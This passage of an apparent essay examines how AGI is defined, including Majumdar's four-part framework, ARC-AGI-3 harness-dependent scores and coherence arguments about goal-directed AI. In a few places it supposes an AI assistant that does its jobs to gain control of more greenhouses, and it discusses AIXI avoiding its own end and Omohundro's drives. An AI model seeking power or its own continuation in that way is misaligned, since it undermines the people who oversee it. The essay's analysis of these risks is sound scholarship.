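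and the agent plays safe. On the other reading, the agent assumes the lowest reward that the environment can pay, which here is 1 per step. Action 2 is then worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left(2^{-t}\cdot 2 + (1 - 2^{-t})\cdot 1\right) = \tfrac{4}{3},$$

and the agent takes the risk every time. The rewards, the discount and the probabilities are the same in both calculations. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and AIXI computes from outside the world it acts on, so nothing in that world could kill it anyway. Whether such an agent avoids its own end depends on the value its designers give to a history that stops.

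## What has to be fixed before a system counts as general?

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure gives every agent a single number because it fixes in advance which environments to include, how much weight each one gets and what success in them means. People who say that a system is or isn't an AGI usually specify none of this. Majumdar (2026), in the preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that their claims are therefore undefined, and so neither true nor false. He lists what a speaker has to supply, then derives several limits on what anyone can know about a general system. The list is useful, but most of the limits are weaker than he says.

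### Four blanks to fill in

Suppose a company sells an assistant for running greenhouses and calls it general. Majumdar would ask the company for four things:

- **A task family**, $\mathcal{T}$: the jobs that could come up. Each job consists of an environment and a rule for scoring what happens in it.
- **A task distribution**, $\mu$: how likely each job is.
- **A performance measure**, $\Pi$: the score the assistant earns on a job, usually from 0 to 1.
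- **A resource budget**, $B$: limits on computation, memory, practice attempts, time and the use of outside tools.

He writes the claim that agent $A$ is an AGI as

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B),$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The same assistant might be general for a tomato farm that allows it a day per job, but not for an orchid nursery that wants an answer within a minute. Earlier definitions fill some of the blanks. Universal intelligence is one choice of distribution, and Wang's AIKR is a condition on the budget.

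### Three phrases that leave them blank

Majumdar discusses three popular one-line definitions. One of them, "human-level intelligence", fails because people differ in ability, schooling and tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, a way of combining the scores or a time limit. An assessor can repair the definition by choosing these, for example by taking 500 greenhouse jobs, giving a sample of growers a day for each job, and using their median score as the pass mark. Majumdar also objects that humans aren't general, since they fail at large sums that machines do easily. This doesn't affect the repaired definition, which uses human scores only to set the pass mark.

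Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take the second objection further. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time, isn't good at chess compared with the best computers, and seems good only because other humans are worse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had argued that the human brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. The two sides assume different limits on resources, and humans may well be general with unlimited resources but specialised within a human lifetime.

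"Can solve any problem" doesn't work as a definition of a general system, because there are problems that no program can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. The definition can exclude such problems, but then it covers only a particular set of problems, and its meaning depends mostly on which problems are in that set.

The requirement that a general system "can learn anything" conflicts with the *no-free-lunch* theorem, which critics had also cited against universal intelligence. Wolpert and Macready published the best-known version in 1997. Suppose a greenhouse has four warning lights, each of which either means trouble or doesn't, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible greenhouses. A learner finds out what three of the lights mean and has to guess the fourth. Whatever it has seen, exactly two of the 16 greenhouses fit, and the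 fourth light means trouble in one of them. If all 16 are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time, so a learner that expects the fourth light to resemble the others does no better than one that expects it to differ. In real greenhouses the lights may well resemble each other, and then the first learner does better, but only because its built-in assumption matches the distribution.

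Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no definition covering every computable task is feasible. Legg and Hutter's reply about unequal weights applies here too. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But tasks can share machinery. A pocket calculator uses the same small circuit to add any of the roughly $10^{16}$ pairs of numbers with up to eight digits.

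### Vague or undefined?

"Undefined" is too strong a word for clear cases. Nobody has fixed a cut-off for "tall", but a man of 2.2 metres is tall on any sensible cut-off. Majumdar himself lets a speaker name a class of distributions instead of a single one. He also proves that for a finite task family $\{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m\}$, an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task:

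$$\inf_\mu \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)] = \min_j \Pi(\tau_j, A; B).$$

This provides a definition that works for every distribution, although he takes it to rule one out. An agent is general if it meets the required standard on every task in the family. This definition is very demanding, and it depends entirely on the list of tasks, since one impossible task would disqualify every agent. But it is precise and doesn't require choosing a distribution.

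Majumdar also calls forecasts of AGI's arrival category errors when they name no distribution. Forecasts can also depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Different framings of a single definition could move the estimates by ten to 15 years. The report adds that people who share a definition and the same data still often disagree widely, so completing the definition would remove only part of the dispute.

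### Nine requirements

With the four blanks filled in, an agent still has to satisfy nine axioms. The first is breadth:

$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the minimum score that counts as success on a single task, and $\delta$ is the largest share of tasks a system may fail. With $\theta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the greenhouse assistant has to score at least 0.8 on at least 95% of tasks.

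The other core axioms require the agent to become competent at a new task after limited practice, to do better on new tasks by learning from earlier ones, to combine skills without a steep rise in the resources needed, and to cope with small changes such as a reworded instruction. Four more cover autonomy, tool use, calibration (the agent's stated confidence must match how often it succeeds) and obedience to constraints such as safety rules. Majumdar requires all nine.

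The axiom on tools requires them to raise the agent's average score by at least a fixed amount, which can exclude an agent that already scores very well without them. Suppose the amount is 0.05 and the agent averages 0.97 without tools. The highest possible score is 1, so tools can add at most 0.03, and the agent doesn't count as an AGI. The axiom about learning from earlier tasks would likewise exclude an agent that needs no practice.

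The constraint axiom matters more for arguments about danger. A machine that meets the other eight requirements but often breaks its safety rules is not an AGI under this definition. This resembles requiring an intelligent machine to respond to moral reasons, and it has the same weakness, because the excluded machine is still just as capable.

### How small a change can remove the label?

Suppose the assistant succeeds at every job except those that involve orchids. At one greenhouse, orchids make up 4% of the jobs, so it succeeds on 96% of them and meets a 95% threshold. A second greenhouse has the same kinds of jobs, but orchids make up 6%. The assistant now succeeds on 94% and no longer counts as general, although its code has not changed.

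This is Majumdar's fragility theorem in miniature. He measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tasks:

$$d(\mu, \mu') = \sup_{S} |\mu(S) - \mu'(S)|.$$

The distance between the two greenhouses is 0.02. He draws a much stronger conclusion, that if an agent fails any task, "arbitrarily small" shifts can remove the label.

His proof doesn't support this. It mixes the original distribution with a single task that the agent fails, and gives that task probability $\eta$. Breadth then fails whenever $\eta$ is greater than the tolerance $\delta$. With a tolerance of 5%, the proof covers only shifts of more than 5 percentage points.

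Smaller shifts can be enough for an agent near the bar, as the orchids show, but there is a limit. Let $F$ be the set of tasks the agent fails, and let $m = \delta - \mu(F)$ be its margin. By the definition of distance,

$$\mu'(F) \le \mu(F) + d(\mu, \mu').$$

If the shift is no larger than $m$, the new failure rate is at most $\delta$, and the agent still satisfies the axiom. The assistant in the first greenhouse has a margin of 1 point, so it still satisfies the axiom after a shift of half a point. An assistant that succeeds on 99.9% of jobs has a margin of 4.9 points. But for any shift, however small, an agent close enough to the bar can lose the label, as with any exam that has a pass mark.

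An arbitrarily small shift in the mix of jobs can violate one of the other axioms, calibration, because it has to hold for every range of confidence levels, however rarely the agent uses them. The assistant might never report a confidence of exactly 83% in the first greenhouse, but report it for one rare job that it fails. If that job turns up even once in a billion after the shift, the assistant's success rate at 83% confidence is zero and the axiom fails. Majumdar doesn't use this argument, and an assessor could avoid the problem by checking only ranges that contain at least, say, 1% of jobs.

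A margin protects an agent only from small shifts in its tasks. Moving the assistant to an orchid nursery could raise its failure rate from 4% to 100%. A rival who knows about the orchids can also cause the shift deliberately by sending the assistant only orchid tasks. So a company that wants its claim to hold for new customers should publish the failures along with the percentage.

Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar slip. The last step of the proof works only when the robustness axiom's own tolerance is zero. He argues that the axiom fails if some small change to the tasks, such as rewording them, hurts the agent on any share of tasks above zero. But if the axiom allows 5% and rewording hurts the agent on 1% of tasks, the agent passes.

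His result on learning from earlier tasks is an inequality:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true average} - \text{practice average}]\,\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of practice tasks and $I$ measures how much the adapted agent depends on which tasks it happened to practise on. With $n = 100$ and $I = 0.5$, the expected gap between practice scores and scores on new tasks is at most 0.1. If $I$ falls to 0.125, the limit falls to 0.05. The less the agent has absorbed about particular practice tasks, the better its practice score predicts its true score. Majumdar draws the opposite lesson, that practice scores are poor evidence when $I$ is small. A lemma in his appendix goes further wrong. It limits the benefit of practice by the information that the practice tasks carry about the new task. Under his assumptions the tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution,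 so that information is zero and practice can never help on average. But one of his axioms requires it to help, so if the lemma were true, no agent could be an AGI.

### Can anyone check whether a system is general?

Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no computer program can reliably tell which agents are AGIs. He concludes that an AI can't certify its own generality and that plans for AI to improve itself by certifying each successor are ill-posed.

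He relies on Rice's theorem: if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others don't, no program can sort them all correctly. For example, an assistant could be built to run some program $P$ first and then, if $P$ finishes, do an excellent job in the greenhouse. It is a good assistant only if $P$ finishes, so a checker that could recognise every good assistant could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

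Majumdar's budget allows a time limit of one hour for each job. If $P$ is still running after an hour, the assistant has failed the job, even if $P$ would have finished eventually, so the checker never has to wait longer than that. With 10,000 jobs, it can run the assistant on each and add up the probabilities of the jobs on which it succeeds. That takes up to 10,000 hours, or ten hours on a thousand machines. An assistant that uses random numbers is harder to check exactly, but it can make only finitely many random choices in an hour, so the calculation still ends.

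The undecidability argument therefore fails if the set of tasks is finite, the running time is bounded, and the robustness axiom tests only a finite list of changes. Majumdar's proof treats a run that exceeds its budget as a computation that never ends, but a checker can use a clock to detect when the budget has run out. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this bounded test, because the theorem concerns what a program would eventually do and the test depends only on what the program does before the deadline.

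Making the task family infinite isn't enough to restore the argument. If a computer can list the tasks with their probabilities, the checker can work through them until it has covered 99.9% of the probability. This gives the success rate to within 0.1 percentage points, so the result is inconclusive only for agents that close to the threshold.

Majumdar also considers limiting the checker to the agent's budget. An assistant with an hour per job can't spend an hour on each of 10,000 tests within that hour. This shortage of time seriously limits self-certification, but it has nothing to do with undecidability.

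In practice, assessors test a sample of jobs rather than every possible one. An agent that failed 5% of jobs would pass 100 random ones in a row with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so a clean run of 100 is good evidence that an agent fails less often than that. Majumdar argues that no finite sample can settle the question for every distribution. That is nearly right for agents close to the bar, because telling a 95% success rate from 94.9% with much confidence takes roughly 200,000 jobs. But his proof compares a distribution in which the agent always succeeds with one in which it fails more than 5% of the time. If it fails 6% of the time, 100 jobs will reveal at least one failure with a probability of 99.8%. A sample can't, however, show how the agent would do on jobs the assessor never thought to include.

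### The definitions in use

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This definition leaves open how to weight different jobs when measuring "most". Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $20,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $60,000 each. A system that outperforms only the clerks would be an AGI if every job counts equally, because clerks are 60% of the workers, but not if jobs are weighted by pay, because clerks earn only a third of the wages.

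Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed graded levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. They classify a system by its breadth, narrow or general, and by its performance, measured by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI systems on ten cognitive abilities taken from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. A system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten scores 100%. They explicitly weight each ability at 10%, so a system with full marks on everything except storing long-term memories scores 90%. If the weights were set for a job in which that ability mattered as much as the other nine together, the same system would score 50%.

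Goldfeder and colleagues sort such definitions by two questions. The first is whether the system must be able to do the tasks straight away or only learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Their own proposal, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no skill.

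| Definition | Tasks and their weights | What counts as success | Resource limits | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's charter** | Economically valuable work, with "most" unexplained | Outperforming humans | None stated | Required |
| **Morris and colleagues** | A wide range, without a fixed list | Outperforming a given share of skilled adults | None stated | On a separate scale |
| **Hendrycks and colleagues** | Ten cognitive abilities with equal weights | Matching a well-educated adult | None in the definition | Not mentioned |
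| **Chollet** | A scope that the assessor states | Learning new skills efficiently | Counts prior knowledge and experience | Not mentioned |
| **Goldfeder and colleagues** | Anything "important" | Learning to exceed humans | Speed of learning matters, but with no limit | Not mentioned |

Goldfeder and colleagues fault the charter for requiring tests on an ever-growing set of tasks. They consider a definition based on learning easier to assess because one can time how fast a system adapts. This gives them a performance measure, but someone still has to choose the family of tasks the system should adapt to, and a grower and a surgeon would write very different lists of what is important.

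Chollet's definition comes closest to filling all four blanks, but it leaves the scope to whoever runs the test. The researchers behind the ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of his work, have made such choices. Their latest test shows that much can still depend on the budget.

### One model, two scores

In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

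The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra passes a 95% threshold with the Provider Adapter but falls far short with the Standard harness.

Reasoning effort mattered less than the harness. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run cost $26,098. Within the Standard harness, lowering the effort from maximum to medium cut the score to 38.6% and raised the cost to $48,090, because the model needed more moves. Ranking runs by total cost can therefore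 give the opposite order from ranking them by reasoning per move.

The argument over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing histories improved the performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% in the official setup. The Decoder reported OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize responded that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. They also disagreed over whether the official setup had used an outdated interface.

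Each side has a good answer to a different question. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do for a customer should let it keep its reasoning, since a person playing the game would remember the last move too. Someone who wants to compare Astra with another company's model should give both the same harness. Headlines mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, and Constantin admits that her own outlet did this at first. The fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, is still a very large improvement.

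At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI because closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. A better harness wouldn't resolve this objection, which is to the task family itself. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but asks how robust its abilities are, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

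The charter's definition needs different evidence anyway. In an October report on the two ARC-AGI-3 results, EconoTimes (2026) notes that they don't show whether Astra meets the economic standard, and that OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. Business Standard reports lower scores on tests closer to paid work: 72.6% at operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% at automating workflows with several steps. None of these scores compares Astra with human workers, so they don't show whether it meets the standard either.

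OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though users were complaining of faults. The 100% score is comparable with 62.7% only if it came from the Standard harness. If the model gets full marks on every game, reweighting the games cannot lower its score, and testing its generality further would require new tasks.

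Comparisons in the launch material have the same problem with task sets. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional assignments. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model was used.

### Autonomy and wanting

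The charter requires autonomy, Majumdar makes it an axiom, and Morris and colleagues grade it separately. Sarma and colleagues deliberately leave it out, defining AGI by "measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". Even the definitions that include autonomy don't settle what an AGI would want.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to operate without outside guidance, and goal-directed behaviour is the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. A greenhouse assistant that runs for a month without supervision is highly autonomous, even if it only follows the schedule the grower wrote.

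In Majumdar's axiom, someone draws a goal from a list, a fixed procedure turns it into a task, and the agent has to succeed without special reprogramming. The goal comes with the task, just as the environment supplies the reward in universal intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 goes a step further by testing what ARC Prize calls goal-setting, in which the system has to discover what it should aim for. But the designers of each game have already decided what counts as winning. A system that discovers the aim has understood the game, but it may not have adopted winning as its own goal.

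As with universal intelligence, systems with different aims can therefore get identical scores. One greenhouse assistant might meet all nine of Majumdar's requirements because it carries out whatever job it receives, and another because good results bring it control of more greenhouses. They might act very differently when the grower gives them nothing to do, but the definition doesn't cover how a system acts without a task.

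## When does a system have goals at all?

Two greenhouse assistants can earn identical scores on every task even if one only does its jobs and the other has the goal of getting more greenhouses. Telling them apart requires a definition of having a goal. The obvious definition from decision theory, that a system has a goal if it acts to maximise a utility function, is too broad because every system satisfies it, including a broken vent motor that only twitches.

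### The twitching motor

Suppose the motor twitches once a second. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the next action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the motor does } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The twitching motor maximises $U$, because it scores 1 every second and a motor that behaved differently would score 0 at least once. The same construction works for a thermostat, a rock or a person.

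It needs a small change when behaviour affects how long the system lasts. A motor that burns out after ten twitches earns 10. If pausing once would have let it run for 20 seconds, pausing would have earned 19, so twitching would no longer be optimal. One fix is to give the motor 0 for ever after it first departs from its actual behaviour. A simpler one is to give 1 to the complete history that the system produces and 0 to every other history.

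Knowing only that a system maximises some utility function of this kind doesn't help an observer predict what it will do. A lamp that is on or off in each of ten hours has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns, and each pattern maximises exactly one such function. After nine hours, two of the functions still fit the lamp's behaviour. One is maximised if the lamp is on in the tenth hour, and the other if it is off.

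A definition of goals therefore has to exclude most utility functions. Such definitions usually start with the function's *domain*, the kind of thing it assigns numbers to.

| Domain | A greenhouse computer might value | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Camera images full of red fruit | A poster in front of the camera is as good as a crop |
| World states (snapshots) | Tonnes of ripe tomatoes at a given moment | It can't prefer fruit grown without pesticide if the fruit ends up the same |
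| Whole histories | Any sequence of events and actions | Some function fits any behaviour |

The domain also determines which choices count as inconsistent. Suppose a computer pays €50 to replace its tomatoes with cucumbers, €50 to replace the cucumbers with peppers, and €50 to replace the peppers with tomatoes. It ends up with the crop it started with and €150 less. If more money is better, no function defined only over the crop and the bank balance fits these choices. A function defined over histories can fit them, because it can rank a history of rotating crops above one in which the computer keeps its tomatoes and the €150.

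Limiting goals to world states doesn't make the definition informative, because whatever a system does maximises a function that gives every state the same number. The limit can also exclude too much, such as a goal that depends on whether pesticide was used in the past. The state could include a record of past pesticide use, but a state that records everything is equivalent to a history. A compromise is to add up a value for each moment, $U = \sum_t u(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. This sum depends on how long the world spends in each state but not on the order of the states, so a computer running a farm couldn't value crop rotation itself.

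### Coherence arguments

This difficulty undermines a popular argument for expecting advanced AI to have goals, known as a *coherence argument*. Its premise is that a system whose choices can't be described as maximising expected utility will follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. The crop rotation is a dominated strategy if the computer's preferences are only about crops and money. A machine much cleverer than people would presumably correct any such failure that people could notice. It would therefore look to people like an expected utility maximiser, and many believe that such maximisers are dangerous.

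Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted that the machine would look like a maximiser but denied that anything alarming follows. His examples were a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. None of them has a goal in the ordinary sense, yet all three maximise some function over histories, and nobody can exploit them because there is nothing they would pay to get.

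The most frequently cited theorem here is von Neumann and Morgenstern's (VNM). It concerns *lotteries*, such as a 20% chance of frost and an 80% chance of a good crop. If a system's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, each outcome can be given a number so that the system always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Ten numbers are therefore enough to describe the system's choices among the infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes. But the theorem places no limit on what the numbers are. In a world without chance, most of the axioms don't apply. The remaining requirement is that a system that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C, and it would be very surprising if a catastrophe followed from that.

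Shah argued that the twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, because some part of it might predict the future very accurately while having no effect on its actions. The robot would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because they define intelligence by what an agent achieves. Shah anticipated this kind of definition. If "intelligent" already means "driven by goals", he wrote, then the argument doesn't derive goals from intelligence, and people should ask whether they need to build machines that are intelligent in that sense.

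His point also affects the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. A function over histories could be slightly wrong by assigning 1 to one history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The frightening cases, such as Sotala's worry about mislearned concepts, involve a function that is about some high-level feature of the world and specifies that feature incorrectly. These cases assume from the outset that the system has a goal. So does Omohundro's argument for basic drives, since he defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish.

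Shah expected a system that maximises an *explicitly represented* utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that fits inside a machine has to be relatively simple. He did not claim that advanced AI will lack goals, and he agreed that nobody would build the twitching superintelligence. But that is a fact about builders, which one can't prove from the definition of intelligence.

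### Pressure instead of proof

Critics have mostly accepted the argument's logic but disputed its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between VNM coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes goal-directedness to mean consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence pushes systems in that direction even if it doesn't compel them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour.

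Pressure on a machine to become goal-directed might come from inside it. If one part pursues outcomes and the rest moves aimlessly, the first part has a reason to stop that movement, because it wastes electricity. Turning this into a theorem would require assuming that the first part can change the rest and that nothing in the rest resists.

Training is another source of pressure, and the case for it is stronger. Developers usually grade a system on results. A greenhouse computer that keeps paying to rotate its crops gets a lower grade than one that doesn't, so training removes the habit, even if some function over histories would rationalise it. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes. But relying on it means accepting Shah's point, because the coherence theorems don't show that training makes outcomes matter to a system, or that a capable system to which outcomes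 matter behaves dangerously. The training argument also depends on which outcomes the developers grade and over what period. If they grade the computer every evening, training selects for good daily results, which is weaker evidence that the computer plans for next year.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step in the argument. According to this post, none of the theorems people cite, including VNM, states that a system must pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. VNM establishes only what follows if its axioms hold. Suppose a computer prefers two tonnes of tomatoes to one but has no preference between tomatoes and orchids, even when a small bonus is added to either side. It violates the axiom that any two options are comparable, so no utility function represents its preferences. Someone could try to exploit it by offering orchids for its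 two tonnes of tomatoes, then one tonne of tomatoes for the orchids. The computer can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up.

### When is it useful to speak of goals?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that ascribing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system will do. This test doesn't require settling what is really inside the system. People who take the *intentional stance* treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what serves those desires. This contrasts with the *physical stance*, in which they predict its behavior from its construction and the laws of physics.

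Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "if it's colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal, even if the network only reacts to the board and never looks ahead.

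The twitching motor fails the test because its supposed goal is just its behaviour written out again. A simple mechanical rule predicts the twitching equally well.

Dennett's idea becomes a calculation if one compares how well each kind of description predicts what a system did. Suppose a trolley in a large greenhouse moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. It makes ten moves along a wall, all of them towards the corner where the tomatoes are. If it is a device that moves at random, the probability of these ten moves is

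$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^{10} \approx 0.00000095.$$

Now suppose it is an agent with one of 100 equally likely destinations, and it takes the best move 90% of the time. The probability that its destination is the corner and that it makes these moves is

$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{100} \approx 0.0035.$$

The second number is about 3,700 times the first, and including the other 99 destinations could only add to it. An observer who at first thought agent and device equally likely should now be more than 99.9% sure that the trolley is an agent.

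This confidence depends on what the observer was willing to consider:

| Goals allowed | Devices allowed | Odds, agent to device |
|---|---|---|
| 100 destinations | Moves at random | 3,700 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 destinations | Moves at random | 1 to 2.7 |
| 100 destinations | Has one of four fixed directions and keeps to it 90% of the time | 1 to 25 |
| Every possible sequence of ten moves, followed perfectly | Moves at random | 1 to 1 |

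The third row weakens the original verdict the most. Jammed steering is a much better explanation for ten moves in a line than a destination is, because a trolley with jammed steering can go in only four directions. The last row shows the triviality problem. There are $4^{10}$ sequences of ten moves, and if each is a possible goal, the chance that the agent has the goal matching the observed moves is $(1/4)^{10}$, the same as the probability of those moves under the random device. Goals of this kind can explain any sequence of moves, so they provide no evidence of agency.

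The odds also depend on where the trolley is. Along the wall, only one move brings it closer to the corner, but in the open, two moves might be equally good at every step. If the agent splits its 90% between them, the odds fall to about 3.6 to 1, from 3,700 to 1.

### Balloons in a grid

Orseau and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a small simulated world with walls and four coloured balloons. They steered a triangle along various paths and calculated whether it was better described as an agent or a device. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and made the best move with some unknown probability. A device's next move depended only on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. Six kinds of cell and four previous moves make 24 situations, so there are $4^{24}$, or more than $10^{14}$, such devices before allowing for errors.

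The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the path. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 2.3 means that one description assigned the path about 10 times the probability that the other did.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
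| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The triangle's slow trip to the blue balloon shows that a system can have a goal without being good at reaching it. Lassiter and Bent describe a standard score for navigation. If the system arrives, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took. The triangle scores only $36/66$, or 0.55. The odds that it is an agent are still about 100,000 to 1, because a device would have been very unlikely to reach the balloon at all.

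In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon but turned towards the green one before it arrived. Treated as an agent with a single fixed goal, the triangle scores 92.1, against 64.5 when treated as a device. Lower scores are better, so the device description is favoured by about a trillion to one. Allowing the agent to switch goals occasionally lowers its score to 30.3, which favours the agent description by even larger odds. A test that allows only fixed goals could therefore classify a machine with drifting goals as having none, and Wang expected AGIs' goals to drift.

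The choice of devices causes a deeper problem. Suppose the observer admits every computer program as a device. One of those programs is a planner that works out the best route to a balloon, so describing an agent as a device takes at most as many extra bits as the planner's length. If that is 1,000 bits, the evidence for agency can never exceed odds of roughly $2^{1000}$ to 1, however long one watches. This bound means that the two categories aren't fundamentally distinct. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for their computing time. The comparison might then favour agents too much, because their planning isn't penalised, so they also suggest a handicap for agents. They acknowledge that the result is subjective, since it is the probability of agency for an observer with particular background knowledge.

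### Would it have acted differently?

Whatever the prior, this method considers only what the system did. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for stopping the flow of water, but it isn't trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects and it could learn of the difference. The rock doesn't qualify, because it would be the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

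Their main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. There is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now change $q$ to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and let the mouse find out over many trials. A mouse that is after cheese switches to left, where its chance is now 0.7. If the experimenter also changes $p$ to 0.25, so that the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, it should switch back to right. A clockwork mouse that always runs right happens to choose correctly at the start and again after both changes, but it chooses wrongly when only the cheese has moved.

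Kenton and colleagues make this precise by giving each variable in a causal diagram a *mechanism*, the rule that determines it. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is $p$, and the mechanism for the cheese is $q$. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. If the decision rule responds to a change in how actions lead to cheese, the choice is a decision aimed at getting cheese. Under stated assumptions, their algorithms use the experimental results to identify the system's decisions and goals, without requiring either to be specified in advance.

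The test requires changes that the system has a chance to learn about. If the experimenter moves the cheese after the mouse has settled on its rule, even a sensible mouse runs the wrong way once.

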